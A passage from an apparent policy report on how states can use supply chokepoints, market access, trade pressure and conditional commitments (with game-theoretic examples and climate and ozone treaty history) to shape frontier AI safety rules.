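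The same cases show that some supplies are hard to replace. Japan still depended heavily on Chinese rare earths after more than ten years of trying to reduce that dependence. South Korea found photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that transfer a pattern to a chip, much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride. The Netherlands has never let ASML, the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, export one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet produced working chips with it.

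China's chip figures also overstate the effect of controls. Beijing set up its first large state fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American controls, so it would have built up its own suppliers anyway. The 41% counts chips shipped, regardless of how well they perform, and Nvidia was not allowed to sell its best products in China. Moonshot expects to lose six months or more if it cannot rent American chips, so domestic chips are not yet an adequate substitute.

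The objection is therefore mostly right about simple goods and about the long run, but the most complicated parts of the supply chain have gone years without being replaced. Threatening to restrict supply also encourages replacement, sometimes almost as much as restricting it does, because a prudent buyer prepares for both. A government that wants a safety commitment in exchange for supply should negotiate while the other side still needs the good, and ask for something the other side can deliver before it has a replacement.

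### Levers held by smaller suppliers

American developers cannot get their chips without the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which gives these countries leverage over the United States as well as China, but they are poorly placed to use it against the United States because all four rely on it for their defence. The Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines also contain an American-made light source, so Washington could retaliate directly. Recent pressure has instead come from the United States, where Senate bills would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on Chinese chipmakers, ABC News reported.

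China can retaliate against them too. The Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in September 2025. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Taiwan also found it hard to keep up pressure. In September 2025 it announced chip restrictions on South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days to allow talks.

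These states would have more influence if they acted together and asked for little. Washington could easily grant a joint request that American developers share incident reports with these states' governments. A threat to stop supplying machines unless the United States passed a licensing law would not be believable, because carrying it out would hurt these states' own largest companies first.

| Lever and owner | Dependence and replacement | Cost to the owner and likely retaliation | Main use so far | Value for obtaining safety rules |
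|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips (United States) | High for China, but falling as domestic chips improve | Lost Nvidia sales; Chinese mineral controls | Slowing China's AI and military development | Low with China, better with friendly buyers |
| Rented computing (United States) | High for Moonshot; domestic chips are a partial substitute | Lost business for Asian data centres; Chinese retaliation | Closing a gap in chip controls | Moderate, because the owner can restore or end access quickly |
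| Closed frontier models (United States) | High for some cyber defence; open models are months behind | Lost revenue and trust; customers change supplier | Controlling an American company's release | Moderate with allies, if access is dependable |
| Rare earths and magnets (China) | Very high; replacement takes years | Lost sales and new foreign mines; US tariffs and chip controls | Weakening US tariffs and export controls | Potentially high, but China has made no such demand |
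| AI technologies (China) | Low while the best models are open | Lost foreign customers; matching restrictions | Keeping technology at home and preventing misuse | Low |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines (Netherlands) | Very high; ASML has no competitor | Lost sales; US parts restrictions or Chinese export bans | Keeping advanced chipmaking from China | Low alone, moderate in a group |
| Advanced chip manufacturing (Taiwan) | Very high; new factories take years | Severe damage to its main industry; loss of US protection | Controls on Chinese firms; a brief dispute with South Africa | Low, because a threat to the US is not believable |
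| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips (South Korea) | High; the American firm Micron is a partial substitute | Lost sales for Samsung and SK Hynix; pressure from both powers | Following US controls on China | Low alone, moderate in a group |
| Chipmaking chemicals and equipment (Japan) | High for photoresists, lower for simpler chemicals | Customers develop other suppliers; Chinese mineral controls | Restricting China's chipmaking; a dispute with South Korea | Low alone, moderate in a group |

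## Using market access and trade pressure to shape another state's AI rules

A government with no chips or frontier models to withhold may still have customers whom foreign developers want to reach. It can require those developers to follow its rules as a condition of selling to them, without the agreement of their home governments. The EU has done this with the AI Act. The United States has used trade pressure to oppose foreign regulation, threatening tariffs on countries that regulate or tax American technology companies.

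### How the AI Act reaches developers abroad

The EU AI Act's duties depend on where a provider sells its model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in Europe (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024), so that regulators have someone to contact. Some duties begin before a sale, since providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

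Because the EU's rules are tied to sales in its market, an American company that uses a model only inside its own laboratory may have no obligations under them, even though an accident with that model could harm Europeans.

The table lists the main duties, taken from the European Commission's *Article 53* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Its last column is a rough judgement of whether a developer could comply in Europe without changing what it does elsewhere.

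| Duty | Models covered | Could a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | Yes, by showing it only to Europeans |
| Copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | All | Hardly, if the same training data goes into every version |
| Evaluation, including attacks by testers | Systemic risk | Hardly, because the results apply to the model everywhere |
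| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Systemic risk | Yes for an added filter, no for a change in training |
| Reporting serious incidents | Systemic risk | Yes, because the reports go to European authorities |
| Cybersecurity for the model | Systemic risk | Hardly, because a thief can steal any copy |

The systemic risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and hacking, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a provider does not deal with them, the AI Office can fine it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Office can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can accept a provider's promise to fix a problem and make that promise legally binding.

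Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organizations that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe had chosen the wrong approach to AI (Euronews, 2025).

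Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance another way. Christoph expects them to receive more requests for information. For frontier safety, the chapter xAI signed matters more than those it refused, because it is the one about dangerous models.

The AI Office has been enforcing these duties only since August 2026, so there is little record to judge. Christoph compares this with the Commission's enforcement of its law on large online platforms, which began in 2023. The Commission opened cases within months, but none of the early ones led to a fine in the first year. A first year without AI fines would therefore prove little, though it would be more worrying if the office had not evaluated any models by then.

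### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without a treaty. In its *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere because making a single product is cheaper. For example, Apple switched to USB-C charging ports worldwide after an EU mandate. The effect is *de jure* when other governments write similar rules into their own law.

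Bradford set out five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, and its regulators must have the skill to write and enforce good rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or companies would have nothing to change. Customers must not be able to avoid the rules easily by buying somewhere else. Making separate versions for different markets must cost more than selling one version everywhere.

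*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies an extended version of these conditions to the draft AI Act. One condition it adds is that the same companies must sell in many countries. EU chemical rules spread because the chemical industry is global, as the frontier AI industry also appears to be. EU rules for metals did not spread, because most metal firms sell within one region.

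They also stressed that the cost of complying only in Europe depends on when a developer has to split its product. If a rule affects how a system is built, the developer must maintain two systems from early on, which is expensive. If it affects only a feature added at the end, such as a label on AI-generated images, the developer can switch it on for Europeans alone. Several of the Act's safety duties are of the first kind, and developers are unlikely to train a second frontier model just to avoid safety tests.

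### What the numbers imply

A developer facing the EU AI Act first has to decide whether European sales justify the cost of complying, and then whether to sell the European version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. At 15%, a hypothetical company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would have $3 billion in European sales. If it keeps 40% of that after the cost of serving customers, it earns $1.2 billion a year from Europe.

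If compliance costs $50 million a year, the company should stay in Europe. That figure is a generous guess, since in a survey that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 68% of American companies expected to spend $1–10 million on complying with the EU's data protection law, and only 9% expected to spend more. The 15% estimate of Europe's share of the company's revenue is old, but this hardly matters because the share would have to fall to about 0.6% before leaving became the better choice.

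For the second decision, let R be the company's revenue outside the EU, m the share it keeps, and ℓ the fraction of those sales it would lose by offering the European version there. Let V be the cost of applying EU rules to those sales, and D the cost of maintaining two versions. One version for the whole world pays if:

m × ℓ × R + V < D

R is $17 billion and m is 0.4. Suppose V is $10 million and D is $100 million. If the European version loses 0.5% of sales elsewhere, the left side is $44 million and the company should sell one version. If it loses 2%, the left side is $146 million and the company should build two versions. The break-even point is a loss of about 1.3% of those sales, so even a small drop in quality that customers notice could end the Brussels effect.

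The company could also stay in Europe and ignore the rules. The largest fine under the European Commission's *Article 101*, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $600 million. Saving $50 million is worth the risk if the yearly chance of that fine is below about 8%. If the AI Office also took the model off the market for a year, the company would lose another $1.2 billion, and the chance would have to be below 3%. The EU's influence therefore depends heavily on whether developers expect a 36-person evaluation unit to catch them. Christoph cites a recommendation to raise supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030.

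These figures also suggest that a smaller country can impose rules that are cheap to follow. Britain has about 3% of the world economy, and on the same assumptions the company would earn $240 million a year there, several times the cost of compliance. Britain would find it harder to impose a rule that delayed every new model by six months, because the company would lose much less by giving up half a year's British profit than by giving up half a year's lead worldwide.

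Market access gives governments little leverage over open-weight models. A Chinese developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from the Europeans who download it, so it has little to lose by ignoring the Act. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments could instead offer open-weight developers free evaluations and safety certificates as an inducement.

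### Doubts about the Brussels effect

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They model regulation as a game in which companies can comply, evade the rules or leave, while governments compete for investment and try to protect their own industries. The result could be many local regimes, an agreed common standard, one power's rules applied everywhere, or markets so different that companies need separate products. They expect what they call strategic fragmentation, in which governments insist on their own rules for sensitive matters and cooperate where the benefits are clear.

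*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) gives a mainly political reason to doubt that the EU can set AI rules for other countries. The Brussels effect, as Bradford describes it, works through companies' costs, and it weakens if a powerful government pushes back. The US government wants light rules and China wants its own, so neither will leave the matter to the EU. Companies can also stay out of the EU market, and Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The paper describes harmonization within clubs of countries with similar interests as a more hopeful possibility.

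This argument is persuasive about laws but less so about developers' internal practices. Governments can disagree about AI while OpenAI runs one set of safety tests for all of them. Most of the leading American developers signed the code after their own government had come to oppose it, which is roughly what Bradford's theory would predict.

Still, a signature does not show that the EU changed anything, because several of these companies had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to assess severe risks, and some had published safety frameworks before the Act's duties began. Good evidence of EU influence would be a test or security measure that a company introduced only because of the code and then applied worldwide.

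Crum (2025) suggests in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that because the EU's AI Act is mostly procedural and leaves much to be worked out later, its influence abroad may look like experimentation, with other governments borrowing parts of it and adjusting them. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, fits this description. Like the EU Act, it requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative and sets extra duties for models above a compute threshold. But its threshold is ten times the EU's, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

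### American pressure on digital rules

The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US trade representative investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. These measures need not target the industry in dispute. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) quotes Yan Guangpu, an anti-dumping specialist, who points out that the victims may be European exporters with no direct connection to technology. A wine producer facing a tariff, for example, then has a reason to lobby against a digital law.

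Trade pressure can work quickly. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which would have fallen mostly on American companies, and Canada dropped the tax within two days. Canada was in an unusually weak position because about three quarters of its goods exports go to the United States.

The EU has been harder to sway. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European services. The companies named by the trade representative's office included Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. By April 2026 the two sides were discussing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF is a Washington think tank partly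 funded by technology companies. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

In July, American lawmakers called for a Section 301 case against the EU's Digital Markets Act and its Digital Services Act, which governs online content (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day, Trump said the United States would open a formal investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

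In November 2026 the US trade representative proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods under Section 301, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). USTR (2026) based the proposal on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, so its findings are not evidence of pressure over AI. American negotiators could still offer to lower the tariff in return for softer digital rules.

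Little of this pressure has been about frontier AI. Two exceptions concern the EU's code of practice. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft. After the Commission approved the final version that August, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission kept the code despite these objections.

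ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) makes a case for American pressure, arguing that allies' discriminatory rules weaken American companies just as Chinese competitors are catching up. It cites a RAND study that found Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. European rules could reduce safety if they drive customers to less careful developers. But the largest gains were in developing countries, where European rules do not apply, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of regulation. R1 was also cheap and open, which is a simpler explanation for the gains.

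### Separating pressure from domestic causes

Governments often relax a rule while a foreign power is complaining about it. The foreign power can then exaggerate its influence to claim a victory, and domestic opponents of the change can exaggerate it to call the change a surrender. To judge how much the pressure mattered, an official should check whether the foreign power made a specific demand, whether the change met it, and who at home wanted the same thing.

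The amendments that postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules followed months of American complaints about European digital law, but there were also ample domestic reasons for the delay. The European Commission said that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems in carrying out the Act, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

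The package's content is a better test of American influence than its timing. American pressure may have strengthened those who wanted a delay, but it doesn't explain which rules the EU delayed. The package kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies, and gave relief to makers and users of high-risk systems, many of whom are European. It also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

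In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. That December, the Financial Times and other newspapers reported that Washington had suspended it. They described American frustration over trade barriers, including Britain's digital services tax and food standards, but no demand about frontier AI. The episode suggests that Washington will interrupt technical cooperation to put pressure on a partner in an unrelated trade dispute.

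Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it repeatedly put off the bill. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, from unnamed Labour sources, that ministers were waiting partly to align themselves with the Trump administration. No public American demand to drop the bill accompanied that report. Ministers also wanted AI investment, and a dispute over copyright led them to plan a broader bill, which caused another delay. Fear of how the US would react probably contributed, but outsiders can rarely prove that a government has given way to a threat nobody has made.

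**South Korea's AI law.** The documented US pressure on South Korea concerns digital rules in general rather than the AI law specifically. The Korea Times (2026) reported in April that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, hoped to see "outcomes" on such rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU. He was then running Section 301 investigations of all three. ITIF (2026) notes that Seoul had already promised in its trade deal with Washington not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy.

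South Korea's parliament passed the AI law, with its tiny fines, in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the fines did not result from that promise. The government later announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. Korean start-ups had asked for more time, and American companies also welcomed a gentle start, so either the start-ups' requests or American trade pressure could explain the grace period.

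These cases include no documented instance of a tariff threat forcing a government to repeal a rule on frontier models. But pressure could also weaken enforcement, which is much harder to see. The Google fine shows that the Commission will still penalize an American company even under threat. If the AI Office sends questions for years but never follows up on poor answers from American developers, that would be a sign that the threats had worked.

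### How a state can protect its rules

A government can protect its AI rules from trade pressure by making them harder to attack as discriminatory. The AI Act's duties apply to Mistral as well as to OpenAI, but critics can reply that a compute threshold catches mostly American companies. European governments have added to the suspicion that the rules favour European companies. Lancieri and colleagues say that Mistral partly succeeded in shifting EU policy towards its own interests. The AI Office could best answer this suspicion by examining a European provider early and as strictly as an American one, and by publishing as much of the result as confidentiality allows.

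Governments that act jointly are harder for the United States to retaliate against. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wants concessions from South Korea, Australia and the EU, and each negotiates with him separately. If all three adopted the same duty to report serious incidents, the United States would have to punish all of them or accept the rule. Developers would also have less reason to complain, since they could file the same report everywhere. But a partner as dependent on the American market as Canada might drop out at the first threat.

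A state can also recognize another country's rules as equivalent to its own and accept compliance with them. The EU and Japan did this for data protection in 2019, so personal data can flow between them without extra safeguards. Recognition lets the other government keep its own methods and removes duplicate work, which is the fairest objection to foreign rules. However, it offers weak protection if the other country's rules are weak. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans well enough.

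Caputo and colleagues recommended that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators of frontier AI where it can, and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. Their proposed law would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. They also hoped for a "London effect", in which a clear and narrow British law would become a model for others. Their plan suits a middle-sized country because the country would not have to supervise every foreign laboratory but could still stop a dangerous product.

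The plan depends on a foreign regulator whose assurances are reliable enough to use. America's federal testing scheme is voluntary, covers only hacking and is partly secret, so Britain or the EU could hardly treat it as equivalent to a full safety assessment. They could recognize parts of it, such as the result of a hacking test, if the US government agreed to share them. The EU's AI Act already leaves some room for this by allowing providers to prove compliance through "alternative adequate means".

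The EU can also defend itself with the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission investigates, and a qualified majority of member governments decides whether coercion has occurred, so a single government cannot block the finding. The EU must then try to negotiate an end to the pressure. If that fails, it can impose tariffs on the other country, restrict its services or exclude its companies from public contracts.

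The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument takes months to use, while a tariff can take effect overnight. Using it to restrict American services would also hurt European firms that depend on American cloud computing and AI models. President Macron urged the EU to consider the instrument in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but Trump withdrew the threat before the EU used the instrument. To use it to defend the AI Act, the Commission would have to show that a tariff was meant to change the Act. European negotiators should therefore keep a written record whenever an American counterpart links a tariff to the Act, especially if the tariff is officially justified on grounds related to steel or cars.

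## Making a commitment conditional on what others do

A government may be willing to regulate its developers but afraid to do so alone. It can then make a conditional commitment, a promise to act that takes effect only if named others act or a stated event occurs. The stated fact that brings the promise into force is its trigger. There are four main forms:

- A state can pledge to do more if others match it, as the EU did with its climate target for 2020.
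- Governments can sign a treaty that binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it.
- A state can take a first step alone and invite a reply, as the United States did with nuclear weapons in 1991.
- A group of states can reserve a benefit, such as open trade, for countries that follow its rules.

The right form depends mainly on how much a state would gain by holding back while others act.

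### A two-state example

Suppose two similar states must each decide whether to regulate frontier AI or race ahead without rules. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Each number below is the value of an outcome to a state, counting safety, money and power together.

| | State B regulates | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A regulates | 4 for each | 0 for A; 3 for B (5 in the harder case) |
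| State A races | 3 for A (5 in the harder case); 0 for B | 1 for each |

Let q be the chance that the other state regulates. Regulating then brings 4 with chance q and 0 otherwise, or 4q on average. If racing alone brings 3, racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. A state should regulate if:

4q > 1 + 2q, which means q > 1/2

A state should regulate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to regulate. Otherwise it should race, although both would be better off if both regulated. Economists call this a coordination game. The two states want the same outcome, and only doubt about each other prevents it. If one of them visibly regulates first, the other follows, because regulating is then worth 4 to it and racing is worth 3.

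The harder case is a prisoners' dilemma, in which a state that races alone gets a payoff of 5. If the other state regulates with probability q, racing is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is always 1 more than regulating. A state therefore never regulates, however much it trusts the other, and regulating first only lets the other state race alone and get the 5.

A penalty above 1 on racing makes regulating the better choice whatever the other state does. But a state that is racing is unlikely to punish another for racing. If only a regulating state imposes the penalty, k, then racing is worth 1 + (4 − k)q, where q is the probability that the other state regulates, and a state should regulate only if q is above 1/k. A penalty of 2 therefore turns the harder case back into the easier one, where each state still needs some confidence that the other will regulate.

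The two states could also promise each other to regulate for as long as both do. Let d be the chance that the other state catches a breach in time, meaning that it switches to racing before the cheat has gained anything. A cheat gets 1 if caught and 5 if not, or 5 − 4d on average. Keeping the promise brings 4, so the promises hold if:

5 − 4d < 4, which means d > 1/4

A treaty that takes effect only if both states ratify it gives similar protection at the start. Each state gets 4 if both ratify, but if either stays out, both race and get 1. A state therefore risks nothing by ratifying first. But once the treaty is in force, each state is tempted to cheat as before.

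The one-in-four threshold for detection assumes that both states know the numbers, care only about their own average result, and never raise a false alarm. It also assumes that the victim of a breach is able and willing to start racing at once. If false alarms ended the agreement one time in ten, keeping the promise would be worth only 3.7, and d would have to be above about 1/3. The payoff from racing alone matters even more. If it were 13, d would have to be above 3/4.

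Anyone who shares Bessent's fear of China getting ahead in effect puts a very large number in that box. A short test before release is probably closer to the easier case, while a long pause in training is closer to the harder one.

### People match others, but not quite

Real people are less calculating than the states in the example. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member of the group. It therefore earned the group 1.6 but left the giver 0.6 worse off, so a purely selfish player would give nothing.

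The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average gift by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. They knew the table might determine their actual earnings and they would play only once, so they had no reputation to protect. Half gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more.

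Even the conditional cooperators usually gave a little less than the other players' average. Only four of the 22 matched that average exactly, and only 11.9% of the entries in the group's tables were above it. Small shortfalls compound over repeated rounds, so if everyone gave 80% of what the others gave last time, gifts of 10 tokens would fall to about 3 after five rounds. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) later traced the decline of cooperation in repeated games to this imperfect matching.

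The sample was small, although a Russian replication listed in FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?* found a similar share of conditional cooperators. Governments also differ from students in that they can bargain and retaliate. Still, a government that pledges to match others' efforts can easily give slightly less, so it is safer for the pledge to name the amount.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

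A shared danger can make cooperation easier. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argued that if countries know where a catastrophe begins and avoiding it is clearly worth the cost, the threat of catastrophe enforces their agreement, because a country that cheats would bring the catastrophe on itself.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this idea on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost a large sum, normally €15. The players announced non-binding pledges before they bought any chips.

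| Chips the group needed | Loss per player | Average pledge | Average purchase | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | Unknown, €10–20 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Unknown, 100–200 | €15 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Unknown, 100–200 | Unknown, €10–20 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

The players coped well with not knowing how bad the disaster would be. When they did not know the threshold that would trigger it, they pledged about as much as before but contributed only half as much.

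The prices explain why. If a group is on course for exactly the 150 chips it needs, a player who buys none saves €6 but loses €15 because the group falls short. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gets back only €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from the lower risk and €0.05 is the usual return on a chip. The whole group would gain €2, so each player hopes that someone else will pay.

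By the same arithmetic, buying the expensive chips becomes worthwhile for each player only when the range of uncertainty is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found such a dividing line. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that no group succeeded when the threshold was somewhere between 140 and 160, but 40% did when it was between 145 and 155.

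Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through the game could help groups that began without knowing exactly how much they needed to give. Their 240 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds. Groups that knew from the start that they needed $120 reached it 90% of the time. Among groups that knew only that the figure was between $0 and $240, 30% gave at least $120. The share was 40% with a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156, and 70% with one that narrowed it to $108–132. With only ten groups in each version, even the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, although the narrower warning clearly increased the amounts people gave.

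Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be for people to lose control of it, so an agreement to stop short of that level would probably attract generous pledges and poor compliance. Negotiators can instead choose a visible line, such as a score on an agreed test. But crossing that line would not in itself cause a disaster, so governments would have to add rewards or penalties themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions on countries that stay outside an agreement, or technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them.

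### The EU's offer to cut emissions further

In 2007 EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They wrote that target into law the following year, according to EUbusiness. They also offered a 30% cut if other developed countries made "comparable reductions" and the more advanced developing countries made "appropriate contributions" (European Commission, 2009).

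At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the other major economies did not respond to the EU's conditional offer. A month later, the EU planned to repeat the offer in almost the same words, according to a draft letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *European Union Maintains Current Carbon Emissions Offer* (2010).

The offer was weak partly because the reward, an extra cut of roughly 1% of world emissions, was hardly enough to change American or Chinese energy policy. The condition was also vague. EU officials explained "comparable" by pointing to a range of 25–40% for developed countries, but "appropriate" had no number, and the offer did not specify who would decide whether others had done enough.

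The condition then became useful to opponents of the higher target, because a minister can support a target in principle while relying on other countries to keep it from taking effect. In May 2010 the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, argued that the economic crisis had made a 30% cut cheaper. The French and German industry and economy ministers objected. France's Christian Estrosi said the EU was ready for 30% if other major economies made "comparable undertakings", according to Wild Singapore News' *Climate commissioner Connie Hedegaard claims that economic crisis has made it cheaper* (2010).

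Estrosi may have sincerely believed that Europe should keep something to bargain with. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a bargaining position from an excuse. One test is whether the government prepares for its condition to be met, for instance by drafting the law it would then need, and whether it tells other governments exactly what would meet that condition.

EU emissions in 2020 were about 30% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic, so the higher target was less burdensome than its opponents had feared. The offer's best feature was its unconditional 20% target, which still committed Europe to cuts when the bargaining failed. Carbon Brief's *How ambitious is the EU’s offer to the Paris climate change talks?* reported that the EU refused to use a conditional target as a negotiating tool at the 2015 Paris climate talks.

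### The Montreal Protocol

Governments designed their conditions much better in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics factories. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so small countries could not have brought it into force by themselves. The United States used about a third of all CFCs, so the treaty could have started without it only if nearly every other large consumer joined. A country that ratified early therefore did not risk giving up the chemicals while most of its competitors kept using them.

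The Protocol also penalized countries that stayed outside it. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and to prepare bans on products that contained them. A non-member could avoid the import bans if the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits, so the penalty depended on what a country did rather than on whether it had signed.

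South Korea felt this pressure strongly. It was making more of its own CFCs each year and could probably have become self-sufficient, but it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to American and European markets. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) recounts how it came to join in 1992. The report also describes an accelerator effect, in which each new member shrinks the market outside the treaty and gives the remaining countries more reason to join. In the two-state example, a higher q also gives a state more reason to regulate when only regulating states impose the penalty.

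Despite the trade limits, India and China would join only if they received financial help. Members created a fund for developing countries at their London meeting in 1990, and membership then grew quickly. The OECD considers the effects of the money and the trade limits impossible to separate. By 1993, world production and consumption of CFCs and halons, the chemicals in the original treaty, had fallen by about 60%.

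The ozone negotiators had two advantages that would be hard to reproduce for AI. DuPont, the main American producer, had announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on sale within about five years, so the cost of complying was falling. Customs officers could also find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they could not easily tell whether a factory had used CFCs to clean a circuit board, and in 1993 the treaty's members decided that banning products of the second kind was not feasible. A country that wanted to refuse imports of software written with an unregulated model would have the same difficulty.

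### Benefits for members only

A lower risk of catastrophe benefits every country, including those that did nothing to reduce it, so a club of cooperating countries needs some other benefit that it can withhold from non-members. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled a group of countries that agree to reduce emissions and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Without penalties, groups held together only if they cut emissions very little. Small tariffs were enough to sustain a large group with deep cuts.

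Whether the tariff goes away when a country complies matters a great deal. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* compares Nordhaus's club with border taxes that only charge importers for carbon. The border taxes achieved 3.4% of the emissions reduction expected from ideal worldwide carbon pricing. The club achieved 33–68%, depending on whether it began with the EU alone, the EU and the United States, or those two and China. In the model, every country ends up complying, so the club never collects the tariff.

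These calculations are about a club that no one has built, and they hold only if outsiders would rather join than retaliate. China, for example, responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. A frontier AI club could offer chips, early access to models or recognition of test results, but its founding members would need to control enough of these that outsiders would be worse off without them. The club would also have to admit a rival that met its conditions, because otherwise the rival would have no reason to change its own rules.

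### First steps that invite a reply

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) compares two first steps in nuclear arms control that had very different results. In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The United States carried out more than 20 tests over the next 19 months.

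President Ronald Reagan's officials had reasons to doubt the offer. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before he announced the moratorium on television, which made the offer look like propaganda. The Soviet Union seemed to have just finished a series of tests, and in 1961 it had abruptly ended an earlier moratorium. The United States was also developing new weapons that it wanted to test, so it had more to lose from a halt than the Soviet Union did.

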